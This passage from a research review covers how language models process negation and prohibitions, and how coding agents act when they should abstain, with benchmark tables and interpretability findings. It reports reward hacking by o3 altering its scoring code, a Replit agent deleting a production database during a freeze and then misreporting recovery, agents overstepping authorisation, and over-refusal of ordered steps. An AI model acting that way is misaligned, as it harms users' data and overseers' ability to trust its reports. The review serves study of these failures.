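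The 77% endorsement rate under "should not" means that the models agreed with that wording 23% of the time, almost the same as the 24% for "should". They disagreed with about three-quarters of the proposals under either wording. This suggests that they took little notice of the "not" and tended to answer "disagree", not that they understood a prohibition as permission. All four models were very small, with between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Among larger commercial models, endorsement under "should not" rose from 25% to 34% in the American group and fell from 37% to 21% in the Chinese group.

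In a later version of the paper, Elkins and Chun had people read 198 of the replies. The original measure had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but the readers found that 39 of them were not. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict by opposing the action. This may be partly because the reply format made the models give a verdict before their reasoning. According to the readers, the models endorsed the action in 34% of cases with "should" and 26% with "should not", so the "not" slightly lowered endorsement instead of tripling it.

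The later version also says that the study did not test obedience. The models gave opinions about what another person should do and were not forbidden to do anything themselves. It is not known whether a model that is inconsistent in such opinions also breaks prohibitions. The results are evidence that some small models overlook "not", which is a problem of comprehension.

### Required actions that agents leave undone

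*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents made many errors of omission, although such errors should be rare if acting were generally easier than holding back. The paper examined programming tasks that test both whether the code works and whether it is secure, and kept only the runs in which the code worked. It then used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the cause of each security failure from the record of the run.

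| Agent's model | Took a forbidden action (% of runs) | Left out a necessary safety step (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 30.0 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 45.6 |

In one run, DeepSeek had to add a "remember me" option to a backup program's login page. It wrote the feature and stopped when the functional tests passed. It had not added a check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would still have worked.

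The task was to build a login feature, and the agent had to infer that the feature needed an expiry check. A model can leave out such a step because it failed to recognise the need for it, so these omissions are not quite failures to follow a requirement. Prompting seems to help. When an agent received advice from a small model trained to spot missing steps, it completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

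The counts are also uncertain, because a missing step leaves nothing in the record to notice. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models agent records that experts had checked, and none found more than 49% of the missing steps. GPT-5.6 Sol had the advantage of being told which runs had failed, but it may still have missed some omissions. The figures are per run, so they don't show whether the agents had more chances to omit a required step than to take a forbidden one.

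Models also break explicit requirements when the alternative is attractive enough. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions said that a state regulation required large purchases to come from vendors with an environmental certificate. These vendors charged nearly twice as much as the others and took longer to deliver. When the rule was stated as a plain command, ten of the 12 models always recommended a certified vendor.

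Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, about what the company would save by ignoring the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, the model that broke almost none of Gamage's rules. Across all the study's experiments, the models mentioned the regulation in the reasoning they gave for 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they had not simply lost track of the requirement.

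In this case, the requirement and the prohibition differ only in wording. Every vendor either has the certificate or does not, so "buy from certified vendors" and "do not buy from uncertified vendors" allow the same purchases. A model that chooses the cheap, uncertified vendor has both failed to meet a requirement and violated a prohibition.

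## Agents that act when they should do nothing

The purchasing assistant in the last experiment had an explicit rule to follow, but sometimes an agent should do nothing even though no rule forbids acting. For example, a user might report a bug that a colleague fixed last week. The agent has editing tools, a task and a user who seems to expect a result, so nearly everything in its context makes an edit likely. The only reason not to edit is that the bug is already fixed, and the agent has to inspect the program to find that out.

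Testing whether an agent does nothing when no action is needed is different from testing whether it obeys a prohibition. The agent can fail because it never discovers that action is unnecessary, or because it discovers this and acts anyway. If every task in the test calls for doing nothing, an agent that always gives up gets a perfect score without understanding any of them.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

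Gloaguen and colleagues took their 200 tasks, in which the bug was already fixed, from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. When scoring, they ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation, so an agent could add a test confirming the fix and still pass.

Given only the bug report, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of tasks, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex did best, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. The table shows how often two of the agents abstained correctly when the prompt included further instructions.

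| Instruction added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the task | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

The scores in the second row are low partly because the agent obeyed a prompt that told it to edit the code. The third instruction also implies that there is something to fix, which may be why it did not help.

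More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a much smaller gain than changing the prompt produced. The gain may be noise, because the model scored only 60.5% in the main experiment, which also used the highest setting.

Better evidence helped somewhat. When the project already contained a test for the fixed bug, correct abstention rose to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and left the agent to install the software it needed, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. Mentioning the option to abstain raised them to 72.9% and 85.0% under those harder conditions.

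The same instruction also made agents leave broken code unchanged more often. In 150 further tasks, the program contained an incorrect fix written by a weaker model, so the agent needed to change the code. With the bug report alone, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the option to abstain, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Both agents therefore left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was correct. The comparison is rough because these bugs were harder, and the agents could fix only about a quarter of them even starting from the original code. But an agent that simply edited out of habit would have edited these programs too. Perhaps the agents saw an attempted fix and assumed that it worked.

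### Tasks in pairs

A test that includes both tasks an agent should do and tasks it should not do can reveal needless action and needless caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as sending email and transferring money. The agent should do one version of each task, but in the other version a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools means that it should decline or ask for clarification. In one example, the instruction is to write a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law, but the file's metadata lists the year as 2024 and the official register lists it as 2025.

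An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. If it acts with probability p whichever version it sees, its chance of passing is

p × (1 − p).

This is zero for an agent that always acts or never acts, and it cannot exceed 25%. The table gives results for three of the 17 models.

| Model | Acted when it should (%) | Abstained when it should (%) | Both versions correct (%) |
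|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with 53.4% of pairs, GPT-5.5 scored 52.5% and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, had nearly the same score but different weaknesses. Gemini acted too readily, while Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

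The average gap of 21 points is fairly good evidence that agents find abstaining harder, because the two versions of a task are almost identical. But to abstain, an agent first has to notice the altered detail, which the other version doesn't contain. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of noticing that detail as well as any difficulty in holding back.

The scoring may also widen the gap, because an agent passed only if it said it was declining or asked a question. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but didn't say it was declining. In another 19.7% it simply went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back.

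Some reasons for abstaining were much easier for models to act on than others. Models got the most pairs right (67%) when the agent lacked a tool the task required and so could hardly have finished anyway. They got the fewest right (28%) when sources of information contradicted each other. When the instructions conflicted, models abstained in only 41% of cases, although they completed 90% of the matching tasks without a conflict.

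Higher stakes did not make the agents more careful. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and in 61.8% of tasks that asked only for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

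### Doing more than the user asked

Agents also make changes when a user has asked only for information. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through, then had another model play the user and ask only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 did more than read and answer in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek replied that it had already implemented it.

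Some real users would have welcomed the edits. A question such as "why is this slow?" can be an indirect request. An agent had also written all the code in these sessions, so many of the earlier messages probably called for edits. In one run, Kimi K3's reasoning included this possibility before the model changed a file.

A clear statement of what the agent may do can prevent such overreach. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs that carried a risk, such as tidying a folder that held the only copy of some login credentials. Claude Code never went beyond what the user had authorised when the prompt spelled this out, but it did in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else.

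The agent program running the model had an even larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the program. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing.

*SNARE* (2026) reports that agents took unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent program and model. It generated scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

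### Steps that are cancelled, blocked or done

In longer projects, an agent must track which steps it should no longer carry out. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave models a project plan and a 44-turn conversation. The user requests steps out of order, cancels one partway through and sometimes brings up a step that is finished or not yet possible. To carry out a step, the model writes a line containing the step's code and the number of the current request.

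In one condition, the model saw only the conversation. In others, it also saw an accurate checklist or a direct instruction at each turn, such as a statement that the step was already done and should not be repeated. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B made each error when it had the opportunity, in ten-step projects and without reasoning first.

| Error | Conversation only (%) | With checklist (%) | With direct instruction (%) |
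|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a finished step | 43 | 11 | 2 |
| Carrying out a cancelled step | 28 | 24 | 9 |
| Carrying out a blocked step | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaving out a step that was due | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusing a repeat that the user had ordered | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Wrongful actions were far more common per opportunity than omissions, so the number of opportunities can't explain the difference. A default toward acting could explain it. The user had usually just mentioned the step and supplied a new request number, so acting was the natural response and holding back went against the latest message. The plan in these runs also had no instruction to do each step only once, which makes some of the repeats understandable.

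With direct instructions, the model made 36 errors in 128 conversations. In 33 of them, the instruction had said that the step was cancelled, blocked or already done. Most of those 33 replies declined the request but quoted the step's code, which the main scoring counted as carrying out the step, so they are not strong evidence that the model could not hold back when told to. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting these replies as errors, the share of conversations without an error rose from 84% to 92%. GPT-5.2 had the same problem when it used a forbidden letter to explain why it was refusing.

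Reasoning before acting made the model more cautious, sometimes too cautious. With the checklist, it carried out the cancelled step in 1% of cases, down from 24%, but it refused 20% of the repeats the user explicitly ordered, up from 2%.

In another condition, software rejected any step that was cancelled, blocked or already done, so avoiding errors depended less on the model's restraint. Under this condition, 99% of conversations had no errors. Such software can enforce only the safety part of a specification, which rules out wrong steps, because it can't make the model carry out a missing step.

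### A deleted database and a cheating model

Needless actions by agents have caused damage in ordinary use. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that a freeze on all changes was in force. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said the agent had instructions not to change code without permission.

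When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. The model generated this explanation afterwards from the conversation, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he then restored it.

Neither account gives the number of freezes during which the agent could have done damage, so the failure rate could be one in ten or one in a hundred thousand. A single case also can't show what effect the freeze had, because nobody knows how often the agent would have deleted data without one. Collecting more incidents wouldn't solve the problem, because which cases get reported depends on the kind of failure. An agent that leaves a database alone doesn't make the news, and an agent that forgets a routine backup seldom does, so reported cases would favour wrongful actions even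 if omissions were more common.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by altering the code that scored its work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Not cheating meant accepting a lower score. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection.

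On a task where o3 often cheated, METR tried adding different instructions and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as scientific research with real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that version could be between about 48% and 85%, so METR could have missed a moderate effect.

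A positive instruction to solve the task in the intended way worked no better than the prohibitions, so the failure seems to come from the strength of the tendency to cheat rather than from negative wording. Misunderstanding what users wanted does not seem to be the cause either. METR asked ten times whether one of o3's cheating plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

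### Why agents act

Agents might act needlessly because training has made acting a habit, because the task seems to offer no other way to succeed, or because they never notice that there is nothing to do. Gloaguen and colleagues' records of Sonnet's runs help distinguish these explanations. The researchers had GPT-5.4 label what the agent did in each run, including whether it explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed.

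With the bug report alone, Sonnet abstained in 130 runs and edited the code in 70. It acknowledged the fix in 90.8% of the runs where it abstained and in 25.7% of those where it edited. Failure to notice the fix was the larger problem, since the agent showed no sign of noticing it in about 52 of the 70 failures. In the other 18, it noticed the fix and edited anyway.

When the prompt told Sonnet to reproduce the bug and then fix it, the agent now acknowledged the existing fix in 159 of 200 runs but abstained in only 131, so in at least 28 of its 69 failures it edited code that it had recognised as correct. With the option to report that the bug was gone, it acknowledged the fix in 81.0% of runs and abstained in 80.5%. Checking first helped agents notice the fix, but the option to stop led them to leave the code alone.

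These counts are approximate because GPT-5.4 found only about three-quarters of what human readers found, across all the behaviours it labelled. It also did not see the agents' private reasoning, so some agents may have noticed the fix without showing it.

Both kinds of failure also occurred in the project-plan experiment. In one follow-up test, Qwen3-235B repeated a finished step 52 times, and in 42 of those replies it never mentioned that the step was done. It checked that the earlier steps were complete and treated the request as a new order. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B repeated finished steps 103 times. In 58 of those replies, however, it first wrote that the step was done and would not be repeated, then wrote the line that carried out the step.

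That contradiction may arise because the model copies the format of its earlier replies, which contained many such lines. Qwen3.6-35B repeated finished steps in 47% of cases when it wrote a line, but in only 2% when it had to call a tool instead.

The results of *AgentAbstain* are harder to interpret on this point. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The information was therefore in the model's context, but the model may not have registered it. In one run it clearly had, because GPT-5.4 wrote out a label marking some material as confidential and then produced the material anyway.

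Agents can also act on a false premise in their standing instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that led agents to follow the existing code eliminated these rewrites. Claude Code made none with or without that sentence. As with the option to abstain, Codex CLI could leave the code alone once it had clear instructions on what to do.

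None of these experiments varied training, so they can't directly test Gloaguen and colleagues' suspicion that reinforcement learning gives models a habit of acting, much as giving no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. *AgentAbstain* offers some indirect support. Correct abstention rose by 13 points across generations of Claude models and by 22 points across Gemini generations, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at abstaining than older ones. Growing general ability can't easily explain these opposite trends, so differences in training are a likely cause.

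But a habit of acting doesn't explain why agents left most of the incorrectly fixed bugs alone. Gloaguen and colleagues' conclusion that agents depend too heavily on how a task is framed fits both results better. An agent that accepts whatever its prompt and the project's history suggest will edit correct code when a bug report implies a fault, and leave broken code alone when somebody seems to have fixed it.

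## How negation and suppression work inside the network

To learn whether a model missed a prohibition or registered it and broke it anyway, researchers examine the vectors the network computes on the way to its answer and change some of them to see the effect. Counting violations can't distinguish the two cases.

### Reading and editing a computation

Suppose a model has to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris". Normally only the last layer's vector becomes a set of logits. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. For layer ℓ, with residual stream h(ℓ), it computes

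P(ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(h(ℓ))).

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into one logit per token. The entry for "Paris" at each layer is the probability the word would have if the output were computed from that layer. If the probability rises and then falls, later layers have suppressed the word. A probability near zero is harder to interpret, because an early layer may hold information about Paris in a form that this conversion doesn't detect.

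Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects the model's output, while the logit lens is only observational. The researcher runs the model once with the prohibition and once without it, saving the internal vectors. The researcher then reruns the prompt with the prohibition, but replaces one vector, such as the residual stream after layer 20, with its counterpart from the other run. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, the original vector carried some of the prohibition's effect. If nothing changes, the vector may not have mattered, or later layers may have recovered the prohibition from other positions in the prompt.

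### Lowering a word or building an alternative

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a network could complete a sentence about a substance that is "not a gas". In suppression, it would raise the logits of many substances and then lower those of the gases. In construction, it would build a representation of "not a gas", close in meaning to "solid", which would then raise the logits of suitable answers.

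Networks learn some attention heads, called negative mover heads, that lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. Zhou and colleagues cite work on these heads by Wang and colleagues (2023), McDougall and colleagues (2024) and Yan and Jia (2025). McDougall and colleagues describe one form, called copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that has already appeared in the text. These heads do the opposite of the copying heads that Niu and colleagues found.

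Suppressing heads are useful even when nothing is forbidden. For example, a model listing several answers to a question has to avoid repeating earlier ones. Their existence therefore supports part of the mechanistic claim, that networks have components for lowering logits, but it doesn't show that networks use these heads to obey "do not".

### Negation that works but loses

Zhou and colleagues built 648 prompt pairs from 162 questions. One prompt might begin "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and its partner "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with "frog" and "dog" as the expected answers. They tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

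A model was accurate on a prompt if it gave the expected answer a higher logit than the other answer in the pair. Sensitivity to negation is a weaker requirement. Let Δ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model is sensitive if

Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(original prompt).

Suppose Δ is −6 on the original prompt and −1 on the negated one. Adding "not" has cut the odds in favour of "frog" from about 400 to 1 to under 3 to 1. The model is therefore sensitive to the negation, but it is still wrong because it gives "frog" the higher probability.

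The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows accuracy on the negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, original prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
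| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The "not" nearly always moved the models in the right direction, but it moved them far enough only about half the time. The choice of answers doesn't explain the low accuracy, which was still only 53% to 64% on negated prompts when Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers for each prompt. Sensitivity was 97% or more, so these models did not simply overlook the "not". However, a shift of any size counts towards sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how strongly they responded.

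### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues traced the process mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and found a similar pattern in Mistral. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the vector at the end of that phrase whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right.

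In the middle layers, attention carries information about the whole negated phrase to the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its next token. To find the layers responsible, the researchers disabled attention a few layers at a time by letting the last position attend only to itself and to the first token, which contains nothing meaningful. This is a fairly mild change, since the last position already gave those two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14. Patching in the attention outputs from the original prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

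They then applied the logit lens to what attention added at the last position. This output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Later feed-forward layers seem to turn these ideas into specific answers. In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component of a feed-forward output promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers found interpretable components of this kind in only eight of the roughly 20 prompts they examined.

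To measure how common construction and suppression are, Zhou and colleagues had another language model inspect the ten tokens that attention promoted most at each layer from 10 to 18. In over 80% of examples, at least one token in at least one layer fitted the idea of "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. In a similar check of the tokens that attention lowered most, words related to Y appeared in over 30% of examples. They conclude that models do both but rely more on construction.

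The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine layers with ten tokens each give 90 chances to find a match, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". A prompt about countries might promote "America" even without a "not". The study doesn't report the same count for the original prompts, which would have shown how many matches arise this way. The better evidence for construction is that the matches peaked at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage.

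*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also found that a small set of attention heads matters a great deal for negation, in a much smaller and older model. Disabling these heads made the model much less sensitive to negation on the main examples but had the opposite effect on a second set, so what the heads do may depend on the kind of sentence.

### How the usual answer comes back

If the middle layers process negation correctly, something in the later layers must override the result. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the last position in Llama from layer 17 to the end, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They attribute the original errors to "shortcut" heads, which promote words that usually go with the negated phrase, such as "frog" with "amphibian", regardless of whether the prompt contains "not". In all six models, the best layer to start disabling attention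 was in the second half of the network.

The reported gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. That is unlikely to explain a 17-point rise. But the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong with late attention disabled, so shortcut heads can't be the only problem.

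Accuracy on ordinary prompts was already close to its final level by the layer where disabling late attention worked best. Attention after that layer helped only with ordinary prompts, and helped them only slightly. Training may still favour shortcut heads, because sentences without a "not" are much more common.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then rose and levelled off. Mere guessing would not make accuracy fall, so the drop suggests that OLMo 2 was learning to associate "amphibian" with "frog" faster than it was learning to override the association. NeQA scores fell and recovered in a similar way as models grew larger. But OLMo 2 was already sensitive to negation early in pretraining, so a failure to detect the "not" does not explain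 its drop in accuracy.

### Weaker retrieval and a stock replacement

Yoon and colleagues gave a different account after studying models trained to follow instructions, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They analysed cases where the model correctly changed its answer to a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

One study found that "not" affects the last position indirectly. In the early layers it mainly affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and the middle layers pass this effect on to the last position. Blocking the direct route from "not" to the last position changed the outcome by only 1.3%. At the last position, negation shifts the residual stream in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3 12B, but in far fewer in Llama and Qwen.

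A shift that is the same for every question can't specify the new answer by itself. Yoon and colleagues found three changes in the later layers that together produce one:

- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens their retrieval of "Madrid".
- Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category.
- Certain neurons (individual units in the feed-forward layers) promote a favoured city, such as "Paris".

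The favoured city tends to be the same whatever the original answer was. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with research suggesting that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. The model would instead suppress "Madrid" and promote a stock reply. This would explain why it so often repeats the original answer when that answer is also the stock reply.

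They tested these components by setting them back to the values they had without the "not". The table shows how much of negation's effect this reversed, measured by the change in the relative probability of the new and original answers.

| Restored component in Gemma 3 12B | Effect of negation reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| One head's input from the word for which it retrieves an answer | 0.8 |
| Full output of five heads | 21.4 |
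| 256 neurons | 24.7 |
| The five heads and the 256 neurons | 35.2 |

Restoring randomly chosen components from the same layers reversed at most about 2% of the effect of negation. So a few heads and 256 of more than 350,000 neurons have an effect far out of proportion to their number, but nearly two-thirds of the effect of negation lies elsewhere.

These neurons are described as promoters, but they suppress more than that suggests. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation caused in them, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26, dividing its probability by nearly 4,000. The log-probability of the replacement also fell, by 1.06, so in this test the replacement gained on the original only because the original fell further.

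### What goes wrong in failures

The changes also occur when the model repeats its original answer, but they are weaker. The best example is a head in layer 31 that helps retrieve the original answer. In successful cases, adding "not" cut the share of its attention on words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failures, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some wordings of the negation, such as "not", and failed with others, such as "never". On those questions, the head's attention to the answer words averaged 8.5% when the model succeeded and 16.2% when it failed, so harder questions don't explain the difference.

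Even so, this head probably reflects the failure more than it causes it. In about 600 failures, Yoon and colleagues removed what five such retrieval heads drew from the answer words, and the model still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the neurons' response to negation reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the neurons.

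It also remains unclear why models repeat an answer more often when they are confident in it. The retrieval heads don't seem to support those answers more strongly. Yoon and colleagues measured how much these heads supported the original answer in prompts without negation, and found no sign of stronger support in the cases that later failed. The support that negation has to overcome must come at least partly from other components.

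### Where the two accounts agree and differ

In both studies, "not" first affects the phrase it belongs to and only later the position where the model answers. Both also find some components that make new answers more likely and others that make the old one less likely. The networks process negation even when they get the answer wrong, which fits the behavioural evidence that models often detect a "not" without acting on it.

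Zhou and colleagues think the network chooses a new answer by combining "not" with the phrase to form a new idea, while Yoon and colleagues think it keeps the category and falls back on a default answer. The difference may come from the questions. Naming a country that is not in Asia requires some information about which countries lie elsewhere, but almost any city correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a default answer nearly always works.

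Researchers could test whether a model constructs an alternative or relies on a stock reply by keeping the category fixed and varying what the prompt excludes. If the model constructs an alternative, its middle layers should promote different countries for "a country that is not in Asia" and "a country that is not in Europe", with China promoted only when Europe is excluded. If it relies on a stock reply, both prompts should promote much the same countries.

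Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to a separate mechanism in the late layers that overrides correct processing, whereas Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is too weak. These may be two descriptions of the same event. A head that still attends to "Spain" despite the "not" is a shortcut head in Zhou's account and a retrieval head with too little suppression in Yoon's. Removing one kind of input to five such heads barely helped Gemma, while disabling every attention head in the later layers, up to half of the network, helped all six of the other models. These interventions differ too much in scale for their different results to be strong evidence that the two accounts describe different events.

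### Where a prohibition takes effect

Neither study tested prohibitions, but Rana applied the logit lens and activation patching to forbidden words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana compared questions where the model's most probable answer broke the prohibition with questions where it did not.

Up to layer 21, the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability in any condition. The word emerged between layers 22 and 27. Among questions with a default probability of 0.8 or more, those the model failed under the prohibition and those it passed looked alike without it, with the word ending at 0.94 and 0.93. With the prohibition, the word's probability kept rising to 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

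A logit is the sum of contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, so Rana could measure which parts accounted for the difference. The table gives the last layer's average contributions to the forbidden word's logit for the same questions with the prohibition in place.

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition held | −1.2 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Prohibition failed | −0.8 | +12.4 | +11.6 |

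Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit and the feed-forward layer raises it, whether or not the prohibition succeeds. When it succeeds, attention lowers the logit slightly more and the feed-forward layer raises it much less. Most of the difference comes from this weaker promotion, not from stronger suppression by attention. These figures leave out the logits of competing words, which also affect the outcome. Still, a gap of about three logits is large, since it changes the word's odds roughly 20-fold if the competing logits stay the same.

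Mann and colleagues report nearly the reverse. In their circuit analysis, early layers suppressed the forbidden word and a few attention heads in the middle layers amplified it. They used different models and put distracting text between the prohibition and the reply, so the order of suppression and amplification may vary with the model or the prompt.

### What the patching shows

Rana then patched activations on 250 questions, half of them failures, replacing the residual stream at the answer position with its value from the run without the prohibition. Replacing it before layer 18 changed almost nothing. In successes, replacing it after layers 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by 2 to 7 percentage points. The increase was 24 points after layer 26 and 38 points after layer 27.

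The figure for layer 27 was guaranteed, because no layer comes after it and replacing its output reproduces the answer from the run without the prohibition. The result for layer 25 is more informative. The last two layers received a vector from the run without the prohibition and still suppressed the word in most cases. They could do so because attention gave them access to the prohibition earlier in the prompt. This suggests that much of the successful suppression happens in the last two layers, which matches the logit lens curve that peaks at layer 25 and then falls.

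In failures, patching after layers 20 to 27 lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 15 points, which implies that the prohibition had raised it. Most failures in the full experiment happened differently. The highest range of default probability accounted for 70% of them, and in that range the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 19 points even when it failed. Only about a fifth of the patched failures came from that range, because Rana chose 50 questions from each range. The patched sample therefore gives too much weight to words with lower default probabilities, for which naming the word is more likely to backfire.

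### Why attention to the forbidden word is a poor guide

Attention to the forbidden word was nearly the same in failures and successes in Rana's experiment. For questions with a high default probability, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both.

Suppressing heads help explain why attention is uninformative. A copying head raises the logit of the word it attends to, while a negative mover head lowers it. Both give the word a lot of attention, so the amount of attention can't show which of them is at work. Finding out would require disabling individual heads, but Rana patched only the combined attention output of each layer. No single layer's attention output changed the forbidden word's probability by more than 10 points, so the suppression appears to involve several layers.

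### Does the concept itself go away?

A model told not to mention a concept could obey by no longer representing it, or by representing it but keeping it out of the text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal vectors whether a concept is present, to distinguish these possibilities. For example, prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe an arctic environment and either added nothing, told it to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one.

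When vectors were averaged over all positions in the text, the difference in the probe's score between prompts that forbade the concept and prompts that left it out was largest in layer 1. The score there was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.76 when it asked for the concept and 0.16 when it left the concept out. But a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", so we would expect a high score even if the model did nothing further with them. The score at the last position alone is a better test. The difference there was smaller, peaking in layer 3 and shrinking in deeper layers.

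The study also used prohibitions that described the concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The average scores in Llama were 0.14 without the concept, 0.55 with the indirect prohibition and 0.77 when the prompt asked for the concept. The order was the same in Mistral and Gemma models. This rules out simple detection of the forbidden words, but it doesn't show that the model keeps the concept active in order to avoid it, because a description also conveys the concept.

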